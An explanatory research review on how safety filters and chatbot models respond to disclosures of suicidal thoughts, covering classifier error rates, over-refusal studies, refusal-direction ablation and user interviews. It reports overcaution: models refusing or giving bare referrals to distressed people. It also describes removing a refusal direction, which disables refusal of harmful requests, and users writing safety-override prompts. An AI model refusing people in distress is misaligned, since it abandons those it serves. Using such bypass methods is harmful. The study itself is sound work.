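MindGuard's self-harm category includes both suicidal thoughts and questions about methods, so Messages B and C would get the same label. Message D, from someone who wants to push a classmate towards self-harm, would probably come under harm to others. The categories therefore sort messages by who is in danger. This makes sense for a therapy app, where a patient who asks about methods is probably at risk, but a general chatbot also gets that question from novelists and nurses. And when the sender is at risk, the chatbot should withhold part of the answer, which the self-harm label alone doesn't indicate.

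### Easy and hard harmless messages

A filter's false positive rate depends heavily on which harmless messages it is tested on. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example. It tests a filter made by Verily, a health technology company that employs eight of the nine authors. The filter is a language model instructed to detect eight kinds of crisis, including suicide, self-harm, abuse and psychosis.

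The team used two sets of messages. Language models generated the first, which had 900 crisis messages and 900 harmless ones about topics like appointments, bills and test results. The second had 794 messages related to mental health from NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, half of them harmless. Clinicians checked the labels in both. The team also tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint and a guardrail classifier from NVIDIA.

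| Classifier | Crises caught, generated set | False positive rate, generated set | Crises caught, Aegis set | False positive rate, Aegis set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 99.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 41.9% | 0.1% | 88.2% | 10.1% |
| NVIDIA's classifier | 75.9% | 24.4% | 90.7% | 11.4% |

Verily's filter wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 harmless messages in the generated set and 56 of the 397 in the Aegis set. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged 1 and 40, respectively. Both probably did worse on the Aegis set because a harmless message about mental health can look a lot like a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, unlike a question about a bill. NVIDIA's classifier had fewer false positives on the Aegis set, but that set includes messages NVIDIA used to train it.

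OpenAI's endpoint has no category for psychosis or neglect, so the 41.9% is a slightly unfair measure of it. It caught 67.5% of the generated messages about suicide but still missed about one in three, even though nine in ten crisis messages in the set stated the risk explicitly.

The crisis messages were simulated, and real users might express themselves less clearly. Ash's safety classifier, which its maker trained on real usage, offers a rough check. In the audit by Stamatis and colleagues, the classifier flagged 456 of the 800 conversations that the second AI system picked out. Clinicians confirmed 80 of those it missed as genuine. Even if all 456 were also genuine, the classifier would have caught about 85% of the genuine cases among the 800.

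### Long conversations

Most tests use single messages or short exchanges, but a person may disclose suicidal thoughts after hours of talking about something else. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested detection in longer conversations, registering their study plan in advance. They inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, up to 200 speaker turns into transcripts of psychotherapy sessions and synthetic conversations. Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians then judged whether suicidal ideation was present.

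F1 fell in every model family as the conversations got longer, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians' average at 200 turns. Because the best models started with very high scores, the decline matters less for a company with a strong model than for one running a small, cheap classifier.

The decline depended on what the earlier conversation contained, not just its length. The team tested twelve of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns, and performance fell furthest when the earlier text was designed to mislead the model. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the lost performance in therapy transcripts and 38% in these adversarial ones. This suggests that in ordinary conversations the models were mostly losing track of the task. A company that uses a language model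 as a classifier could therefore try, at almost no expense, repeating the instructions after the transcript.

In this experiment, each disclosure was a single statement that the model could detect, but people also reveal distress in small pieces. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) spread five worrying remarks across a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, or put all five in one message. Four of the six chatbots they tested met the study's standard far less often when the remarks were spread out. The study assessed chatbots' replies, not classifiers, but a classifier that checks one message at a time would presumably do even worse, because the researchers wrote each remark not to amount to a crisis by itself.

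One solution is to check the whole transcript. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a mental health chatbot called Sona, which does this with Claude Opus 4.7 after each conversation ends. On an outside set of dialogues, the system flagged all 58 in which experts saw ongoing active suicidal ideation and only two of 309 with no sign of a crisis. The comparison left out borderline dialogues, where errors are most likely. The flag also comes too late to change what the chatbot said in that conversation.

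### What happens when real cases are rare

Suppose a therapy app receives 10,000 messages and 370 of them are unsafe, the same 3.7% share as in the MindGuard test. At 90% recall, MindGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B would each catch 333 of the unsafe messages. MindGuard, with a false positive rate of 3.1%, would also flag about 299 of the 9,630 safe messages, while Llama Guard, at 6.6%, would flag about 636. About 53% of MindGuard's flags would be correct, compared with 34% of Llama Guard's.

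These rates are per message, and conversations in the MindGuard test averaged 17 messages from the patient. If errors occurred at random, a patient who was never in danger would have about a 41% chance of at least one false flag in a conversation of that length. The real chance is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in certain conversations. But if the app blocked every flagged message, many patients who were not in danger would eventually have a message blocked.

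Unsafe messages are much rarer in a general chatbot, at about five in every 10,000 by OpenAI's estimate. With the same error rates, either classifier would catch four or five of them. MindGuard would also raise about 310 false alarms and Llama Guard about 660, so only 1.4% and 0.7% of their flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, a classifier that catches 90% of unsafe messages could flag only about 0.045% of harmless ones, or roughly one in 2,200. MindGuard's false positive rate in the test was about seventy times that.

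The error rates would probably be different in a general chatbot, where most messages are about things like homework and computer code, which are easier to recognise as harmless than a therapy patient's account of depression. The generated messages in the Verily study might be a better guide. OpenAI's endpoint had a false positive rate of about 0.1% on them. At that rate, it would raise about 11 false alarms in 10,000 messages. With its 67.5% recall on suicide messages, it would catch only three or four of the five real cases, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. The 0.1% comes from a single false positive among 900 messages, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

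A general chatbot also gets harmless messages that neither study was designed to cover, such as murder mysteries, song lyrics and nursing coursework. These could push the false positive rate back up. The definitions also differ. OpenAI's 0.05% includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while MindGuard's unsafe category is for imminent risk and includes threats to other people. A company would have to measure both error rates on its own traffic to know what share of its flags are correct.

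### What a flag can justify

With numbers like these, a flag is enough to justify a simple response that does little harm if the flag is wrong, such as showing a helpline banner. At MindGuard's error rates, a general chatbot would show the banner by mistake about 69 times for every time it was needed. Most people would lose only a second or two, but someone who saw it every few messages might reasonably get annoyed.

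A flag can also change how the chatbot responds. Farinhas and colleagues tested this with simulated patients who brought up a crisis partway through a conversation. When MindGuard flagged a message, the system instructed the chatbot to respond to the danger. With the model GLM-4.6 as the chatbot, the share of conversations in which it ignored the crisis fell from 25.1% to 7.6%. GLM-4.6 also judged the results and had labelled MindGuard's training data, so an independent judge might have found a smaller improvement. An advantage over blocking is that a person flagged by mistake still gets a reply, perhaps with an unnecessary question about whether they are safe.

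Anything more intrusive needs a second check. The AI system that screened Ash's conversations wrongly flagged 5 of 594 harmless ones. If a second system with that error rate reviewed MindGuard's 310 false alarms from the general chatbot, only two or three would remain, alongside the four or five real cases. In practice more would remain, because a message that one classifier wrongly flags is more likely to be wrongly flagged by another. Still, a second check could leave few enough flags for people to read.

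A flag can't establish that someone is in immediate danger. Sona generated 50 alerts, and clinicians completed a standard suicide screening after 21 of them. None of the 21 screenings found current suicidal thoughts. Some people may have felt better by then, and others may not have wanted to tell a stranger. Glasner and colleagues treat an alert as a reason for a clinician to contact the person and assess the risk. That seems right, and calling the police or suspending an account because of a flag alone would be hard to defend.

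Better accuracy would not make blocking a good response to a disclosure. If the therapy app blocked every message that MindGuard flagged, it would block about 299 safe messages by mistake. It would also block 333 unsafe messages, many of them from suicidal people, who most need a reply.

The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that someone is safe. Peart and colleagues cite a British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Staff could question the person and look at their history, while a classifier may have only one message to go on. If someone writes that they can't see a way forward, a low score is a poor reason for the chatbot not to ask what they mean.

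## Why a model may refuse a person in distress as it refuses a harmful request

Even when no filter blocks a disclosure, the chatbot model may refuse it. Models learn to refuse from examples of harmful requests, and as a result they also refuse some harmless messages with similar wording. Researchers call this over-refusal.

Since 2023, researchers have measured this over-caution with sets of safe prompts that look dangerous. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. For *OR-Bench* (2024), a language model rewrote each harmful prompt as five safe ones that an over-cautious model would still reject, avoiding giveaway words such as "legal" or "illegal". Researchers still use XSTest, as in *Base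 Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). But the safe prompts in both tests imitate harmful requests, and the senders of Messages A and B don't request anything. A model could therefore do well on both tests and still refuse people who disclose suicidal thoughts.

### How refusal spreads from harmful requests to harmless ones

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Most harmful requests also contain harmless wording, such as "Can you help me". In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning links this harmless wording to refusal too. They call such wording a refusal trigger.

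To test this, researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving the documents legally. They gave these harmless versions to a Llama 3 model that had been modified to refuse very little, and it refused 3.6% of them. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When ordinary questions and answers carried 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be much less like the original requests. All the versions were equally harmless, so the model must have been responding to their resemblance to the training requests.

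Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and tracked how often the models refused during training. As the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more prompts that only looked harmful. The two larger models eventually refused more than 90% of the harmful prompts, but their refusal rate for the harmless ones also passed 20%.

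Their explanation is that training on one prompt, x, changes the model's response to another prompt, x′, roughly in proportion to the similarity between them:

change in P(refusal given x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K measures how similarly two prompts would change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It stayed high between harmful prompts and their lookalikes throughout training, so teaching the model to refuse harmful prompts also taught it to refuse the lookalikes. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) adds that the stock refusal sentence in the training examples contributes to the problem, because formulaic openings make models more sensitive to superficial cues.

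These experiments concern requests, but the same process could plausibly affect disclosures. Message C combines a description of despair with a dangerous question. If developers train a model on messages like C paired with flat refusals, the model learns to refuse the question but may also learn to associate the despair with refusal. It might then refuse Message A, which describes the same despair but asks no question.

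### Eight models, three datasets and four prompts

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel and colleagues tested refusals of disclosures directly. They used 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, 1,500 posts from a social media dataset called SH-Detection, and 243 posts about self-harm from X, formerly Twitter, in a dataset called X-Sensitive. They gave each post to eight models with four different prompts:

- **Baseline**: the post, with an instruction to reply "with kindness, clarity, and helpful information".
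- **Labels**: the post and a description of the risk signs in it.
- **Protocol**: the post and instructions for replying, developed with clinicians on the team.
- **Both**: the post, the labels and the protocol.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, evaluated every reply twice without being shown which model or prompt had produced it. One evaluation classified whether the reply was a refusal, which included explicit refusals ("I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that"), bare referrals and generic sympathy that would fit almost any post. The other checked for 29 possible faults, such as ignoring signs of suicide risk, giving wrong information, or agreeing with the person's harsh judgment of themselves. A reply with at least one fault counted as risky.

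At baseline, a few models produced most of the refusals. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 19%. GPT-4o-mini refused 3% to 7%, never explicitly. The other five models refused less than 3% in every dataset. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are small models by current standards, and Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to what a user of a leading chatbot would see today. They are more relevant to businesses that build apps on small, cheap models.

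The table gives the results for the r/SuicideWatch posts.

| Model | Refusals at baseline | Risky replies at baseline | Risky replies with labels | Risky replies with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.5% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 55.5% | 71.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.3% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% | 3.0% |
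| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7% | 63.9% | 62.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 2.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% |

MedGemma, a model for medical uses, almost never refused, yet it had the highest share of risky replies. A company that measured only refusals would have rated it among the best of the eight models.

### Why labels did less than instructions

On the r/SuicideWatch posts, labels identifying a post as being about suicide significantly increased the share of risky replies in four of the eight models and reduced it in none. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, but its risky replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

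For r/SuicideWatch, the labels came from a classifier that looks for themes such as loneliness, self-hate and feeling like a burden. The prompt presented these as signs of suicide-related distress and told the model not to mention the labels. That instruction may have backfired, because a model told not to mention the labels might also avoid the subject of suicide. Most of the added faults were failures of attention, which include failing to respond to signs of suicide risk. The protocol prompts contained a similar instruction, but in the most serious cases they also told the model to say plainly that it was concerned the person might be in crisis.

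In the other two datasets, the label indicated only that human annotators had marked the post as self-harm, and the results were mixed. Across all three datasets, labels significantly increased risky replies in seven of 24 comparisons and reduced them in five. The worst result was Gemma-3-27B's on X-Sensitive, where the share of replies containing inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Such errors included irrelevant or unreliable support resources and unnecessary advice to escalate.

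The protocol worked far more consistently, reducing risky replies in every comparison except 2 of the 24, which were gpt-oss-20b and Gemini-3.8-Flash on X-Sensitive. It has three levels of concern, and in the protocol-only condition the model had to choose the level itself. At the crisis level, the reply expresses concern, briefly acknowledges the person's distress, gives emergency and crisis line numbers, encourages the person to contact someone they trust, and asks whether they are safe. It stays under about 150 words and offers no general advice.

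With the protocol alone, Phi-4-mini still refused 10.7% of the r/SuicideWatch posts, about half its baseline rate. With both the protocol and the labels, it refused 0.7%. The labels seem to help when they come with instructions for using them. However, the protocol-only prompt also contained instructions for all three levels and a list of suicide warning signs for choosing between them, while the combined prompt gave instructions only for the chosen level. The shorter prompt may have been easier for a small model to follow, or the list of warning signs may have triggered refusals.

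### How much the protocol result proves

The size of the improvement is probably partly due to the scoring. The list of faults includes ignoring suicide risk, failing to admit an AI system's limits and failing to refer the person to professionals. The protocol requires the model to address the risk and direct the person to human help, so a model that followed it would avoid several faults automatically. A 150-word reply with no advice also has little room for false information. Clinicians helped validate the measures, but neither they nor the AI judge could determine whether a suicidal person would have found the replies helpful.

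The protocol's crisis level is also broad enough to cover anyone who expresses thoughts of wanting to die, so it would probably include Message A, from someone who wishes not to wake up. Krishnan and colleagues recommend a safety plan for passive ideation, so they would probably find the crisis reply too brief and too focused on emergencies.

Goel and colleagues also did not test whether models using the protocol still refused method requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts affect a model's general readiness to refuse more than its ability to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. A protocol that made a model engage with everyone could therefore also make it more willing to answer the question in Message C. Testing for this would require method requests alongside the disclosures.

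Each of Goel and colleagues' tests consisted of one post and one reply, so their results can't show whether a model that follows the protocol once would keep doing so. Nepal and colleagues designed longer conversations, in which the simulated person turns down the offer of outside help up to ten times. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which draws on a survey of 53 people and interviews with 16, describes a refusal as part of a longer experience that began with what people expected of the chatbot and continued after they read the reply.

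### A direction for refusal

Goel and colleagues also examined what happens inside a model when it refuses a disclosure. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to a behaviour.

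Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal in each of 13 open models. They ran a model on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

d = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

The result, d, points from the typical harmless instruction towards the typical harmful one. To test whether this direction contributes to refusals, and doesn't merely accompany them, the researchers changed the activations while the model was running. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it:

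h′ = h − (h · u)u

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the changed one, and u is d scaled to length 1. The model keeps everything else in its activations but can no longer represent anything along d. With the direction removed, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction to harmless requests, the models refused them. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

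Goel and colleagues built the same kind of direction from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, after removing the few harmful ones that mentioned suicide or self-harm. They then measured how far each disclosure's activations lay along this direction. If refusals of disclosures were unrelated to refusals of harmful requests, this score shouldn't predict which disclosures a model refuses.

The score did predict refusals in the two models that refused most. The researchers measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen disclosure the model refused scores higher than a randomly chosen one it engaged with. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For explicit refusals, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and from 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. It was lower, between 0.68 and 0.89, when they also counted bare referrals and generic sympathy.

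The evidence from other models is limited because they rarely refused. On SH-Detection, the score was 0.94 for Gemma-3-27B's explicit refusals, of which there were 23. For gpt-oss-20b, which had 20 refusals of any kind, the score was 0.49, no better than guessing.

### What happened when the researchers removed it

Goel and colleagues removed the direction from Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each model on every post it had refused at baseline and an equal number it had engaged with, generating new replies with and without the direction. The refusal rates below are therefore much higher than the rates across all posts. Phi-4-mini had refused half of the selected r/SuicideWatch posts at baseline, but only about 35% of its new replies to them were refusals even with the direction intact, so whether a particular person gets a refusal may depend partly on chance.

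Removing this direction reduced explicit refusals in Phi-4-mini from between 20% and 31%, depending on the dataset, to less than 1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of every kind fell from between 30% and 39% to less than 1%. Removing a random direction had little effect, so the result depended on this particular direction and not on disturbing the model in general.

However, the share of risky replies rose in five of the six comparisons and stayed at 21.7% in the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B on X-Sensitive. On the r/SuicideWatch posts, the share rose from 44.7% to 71.4% in Phi-4-mini and from 48.2% to 71.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. Both models also became less likely to mention the risk of suicide or self-harm. Some of the increase in risky replies may come from the scoring, because most of the 29 faults can occur only in a reply that says something substantive. But the scoring can't explain why the models mentioned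 the risk less often.

Removing the direction would be a bad way to repair a chatbot, because it also stopped the models from refusing most generic harmful requests. Phi-4-mini's refusal rate for these fell from 95% to 12%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 87% to 2%. The altered model might stop refusing Message B, from the person who has decided to act tonight, but it would probably also answer the dangerous question in Message C.

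The clinicians' protocol had shifted activations away from refusal, as removal had. To find out whether this explained the protocol's benefits, the researchers measured the average shift and reversed it while Phi-4-mini was following the protocol. On the r/SuicideWatch posts, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies were risky, compared with 44.7% without the protocol. The protocol therefore improved the replies largely by means other than reducing refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, reversing the shift did not bring refusals back, so the protocol must have worked differently there.

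The researchers chose layer 16 as Phi-4-mini's main layer partly for how well it predicted refusals of suicidal posts, which could have exaggerated the effect of intervening there. They repeated the removal test with a direction from layer 21, chosen using only generic instructions. Explicit refusals again fell to zero on the r/SuicideWatch posts, and risky replies rose to 68.0%.

### More than one kind of refusal

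Removing the direction eliminated almost all of Phi-4-mini's explicit refusals of the r/SuicideWatch posts, but 18.6% of its replies were still refusals of some kind. Nearly all of these were bare referrals or generic sympathy.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers built separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of dangerous requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. The directions differed but shared a core. When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing dangerous requests but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety.

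"I'm not a therapist, please talk to a professional" resembles a refusal based on inability more than one based on danger. If Phi-4-mini produces it through a partly separate mechanism, a developer could eliminate "I can't help with that" and still leave many people with only a referral. But Llama-3.1-8B lost both kinds of refusal when Goel and colleagues removed the one direction, so not every model would have this problem.

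### Whether the model takes the person for a threat

Goel and colleagues show that one direction contributes to the models' refusals of both suicidal people and harmful requests. They say this does not establish that the models mistake suicidal people for people making harmful requests, because they have not shown that the direction represents a judgment that the message is harmful.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations for harmfulness, distinct from the one for refusal. To test both, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal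 direction generally left it at "No". A model can therefore refuse a message that it would classify as harmless if asked.

In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a commenter objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to help, so the test might not involve real refusals. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may just make the model produce wording it learned for refusals. If so, a model that refuses someone's disclosure of suicidal thoughts might be repeating learned wording more than judging the person.

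*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar separation in the model OLMo-3. Removing its refusal direction eliminated refusals but barely changed its moral judgments. But OLMo-3's refusals did depend on an internal signal of harm, and those of Llama-3.1-8B depended on a broader range of moral content. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B could therefore refuse the same disclosure for different reasons.

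Models also represent self-harm as a topic. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of four small models, using samples from SH-Detection and X-Sensitive. The best classifier for each model separated self-harm posts from other posts with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 on SH-Detection and 0.70 to 0.82 on X-Sensitive. On X-Sensitive, the false alarms were mostly posts by mental health advocates, posts with content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis. If refusals depended on a signal like this, a model might also refuse Message E, from the parent who asks how to talk to a child who self-harms.

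None of these experiments measured harmfulness and refusal separately in disclosures, but researchers could do so with existing methods. If refused disclosures scored high for refusal but low for harmfulness, the model would be reacting to their wording. High scores for both would mean that the model was treating the disclosures as harmful.

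## What a block or refusal does to the person

When a chatbot responds to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts with a refusal, the person can't tell whether the model treated the message as harmful or only repeated wording it had learned. In interviews and surveys, some people have described these replies as a rejection when they badly needed somebody to talk to. It is much harder to establish whether that rejection makes them less likely to get help.

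### Errors, warnings and flags

*The Typing Cure* (Song, Pendse and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 people about using chatbots for mental health support. The most direct account of a block comes from a 32-year-old woman in Nigeria, given the pseudonym Dayo. When she entered something about suicide, she said, "it just gives this red arrow code and doesn't bring out results". Refreshing the page didn't help, and she felt alone and without support. Childhood trauma had left her afraid of formal care and of being betrayed by other people, so she probably had fewer alternatives than most when the chatbot stopped responding.

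*It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in eight countries, conducted between January and March 2024. Each had had at least three conversations of 20 minutes or more with a chatbot about their mental health. Most described the chatbot as an emotional sanctuary, but most also said that its guardrails, such as scripted warnings and redirections to professionals, had disrupted this. Li, 18, said that being rejected after showing strong emotion felt like losing "your last chance to talk to people".

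Anna, 24, told the chatbot that she had already called her local crisis line and that it hadn't helped, but the chatbot kept telling her to speak to a professional. She had to argue with it before it would continue the conversation.

A.D., 25, had a message flagged and couldn't work out why. He now avoids whatever he thinks might cause another flag, because "it almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". If someone at risk learns which words to avoid, a classifier has less to detect in their later messages. Some of Song and colleagues' participants wrote prompts to override the safety controls so that they could discuss their mental health in more depth. Those prompts could also weaken the chatbot's protection against harmful replies.

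Siddals and colleagues note that these rejections were the closest their participants came to reporting harm. But they recruited largely through forums for chatbot users, and most participants had milder conditions. People who had been seriously harmed by a chatbot, or had given up on chatbots, were less likely to take part. Siddals, who conducted all the interviews and did most of the analysis, also reports good personal experiences of using chatbots for mental health.

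Both sets of interviews are old by the standards of this technology. Most participants in the second study used Pi, a chatbot few people now discuss, and one of Song and colleagues' participants was still using Google's Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Today's leading models almost always recommend human help, but a block like Dayo's is still possible in an app whose developer keeps Azure's default settings.

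The interviews also can't show how common these experiences are. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of students and members of the general public, negative experiences were uncommon. Filters may also let most conversations about personal problems through. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 transcripts of human counselling through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which flagged 2%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, but about nine in ten of those flags were for "specialized advice", which counsellors give all the time. But counselling covers many subjects besides suicide, so a person who wants to talk about suicide will run into a self-harm filter far more often than these averages suggest.

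### Helpline numbers that nobody called

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Respondents spent about 45 minutes describing one memorable occasion in their own words. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts, six of them clinicians. Five of the ten authors work for Microsoft, which makes the chatbot Copilot.

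About a third of the respondents said they had no access to a professional or a friend at the time. A third feared judgement and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. Afterwards, 60% took what the researchers classed as an evidence-based positive action: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew. One respondent described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" that kept them going until they could call their therapist in the morning.

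None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. One respondent became frustrated because "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and eventually went to sleep. Others felt dismissed.

This is reasonable evidence that a bare referral can make a person feel worse, but weaker evidence that referrals don't work. Without transcripts, the researchers couldn't count the people who had received a referral or see how the chatbot had worded it. Only four respondents said they had turned to the chatbot because of active suicidal ideation. The survey reached people through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy organisation whose readers may be unusually willing to seek help. It also had no comparison group, and some of the 60% might have taken the same step without a chatbot.

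Ajmani and colleagues note that helplines reduce immediate risk for the people who call, and they don't recommend removing the number. They propose that chatbots also prepare people to use human help, for example by working out with them whom they could contact and what they might say. *Beyond the Single Turn* treats the wording of a refusal and the offer of resources as separate phases of the experience. A developer could therefore keep the helpline number and rewrite the rest of the message.

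### From rejection to less help

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, coined the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the psychological damage a sudden safety cutoff might cause. They compare the cutoff to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics treats as abandonment. They acknowledge that a chatbot isn't a therapist, but argue that people can still come to trust it and feel safe with it. The paper is a conceptual argument illustrated with a post from a user of the social media app RedNote, and presents no new data on outcomes.

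With the fear of being a burden added, because it comes up so often in the user studies, the proposed chain has five steps:

1. A person discloses suicidal thoughts to a chatbot.
2. The chatbot or its filter cuts them off, and they experience this as rejection.
3. They feel ashamed, or feel that they are a burden.
4. They say less about their suicidal thoughts in future, to chatbots or to people.
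5. They get less help.

The interviews directly support the second step. Li spoke of rejection, and Dayo felt alone after an error message. These accounts show that a block or refusal can make someone feel rejected or alone, but not how often this happens.

The best evidence for the third step comes from people who disclosed to other people. *How do professionals and non-professionals respond to non-suicidal self-injury*, a study of psychiatric outpatients in Singapore, found that unhelpful responses left young people feeling alienated, misunderstood, ashamed or dismissed. A common unhelpful response from professionals was to prescribe a solution without attending to how the person felt. A chatbot that answers a disclosure with only a phone number does something similar.

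The fear of being a burden is harder to establish as a link between a refusal and suicide risk. In the chatbot studies, it is mainly a reason people choose a chatbot. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents wanted to talk to something that "doesn't have to hold a burden". A refusal might confirm a person's belief that their problems are too much for anyone, but that is an inference.

The evidence for the fourth step is good when the listener is human. In the Singapore study, unhelpful responses from professionals led some young people to disengage from treatment, and unhelpful responses from other people discouraged some from reaching out again. Participants in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* also became reluctant to ask for help after someone invalidated them, teased them, or told others they were suicidal. One who had heard remarks such as "you just want attention" often thought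 about asking for help but usually decided against it. Such experiences affected some people more than others, and some who had received support described it as protective.

A bad response may also do harm more directly. *How Do Young Women Perceive Adult Responses* draws on interviews with 27 Australian women aged 18 to 24 who had harmed themselves. Many described adults reacting to a disclosure with silence, anger or dismissal, and the researchers link these reactions to further self-harm.

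All three studies rely on people's memories of how others treated them, and they can't separate the effect of a bad response from whatever else was happening. Two of them concern self-harm more than suicidal thoughts. There is even less evidence for the fourth step with chatbots. A.D. censored himself after a flag, but his account describes him doing so only with the chatbot. Farinhas and colleagues, who designed MindGuard, also warn that treating ordinary distress as unsafe can make people less willing to disclose, but they did not test this.

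The last step is plausible because a friend or clinician who doesn't know about the suicidal thoughts can't respond to them. But no study appears to have followed people after a chatbot refused them and measured whether they got help, felt worse or harmed themselves. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) found no prospective research on how conversations with any kind of chatbot affect young people's suicide risk or help-seeking over time. All four authors work for Crisis Text Line, which connects people in crisis with human counsellors by text message.

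Researchers couldn't ethically assign suicidal people to receive refusals. But when a company replaces a block with a banner or a better reply, they could compare how many people keep talking, come back later or open the helpline link before and after the change. To learn what people do away from the chatbot, researchers would also need to contact them, with their consent.

### Why people keep suicidal thoughts to themselves

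A block or refusal would matter most for people who tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) found that 75.6% of 1,074 American adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone about them. However, *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports two large US surveys in which 37% and 38% of people who had experienced suicidality had withheld it from their clinician.

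Shame is one of the main reasons people stay silent. In those two surveys, more than 70% of the people who withheld something cited embarrassment, and more than half didn't want to be judged or lectured. These figures also include people who concealed depression, abuse or sexual assault. *Suicide-related stigma and its relationship with help-seeking, mental health, suicidality and grief*, a review of earlier research, found that shame, embarrassment, judgement and rejection kept people who had been suicidal from talking about it.

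Many people also fear what will happen if they tell someone. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients in which 70% of those who had concealed suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. Young people in *Non-disclosing youth* most often cited confidentiality as their reason for not telling a mental health professional. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* analysed TikTok videos and found that about a third presented disclosure as something that gets punished, while only 4% mentioned being a burden.

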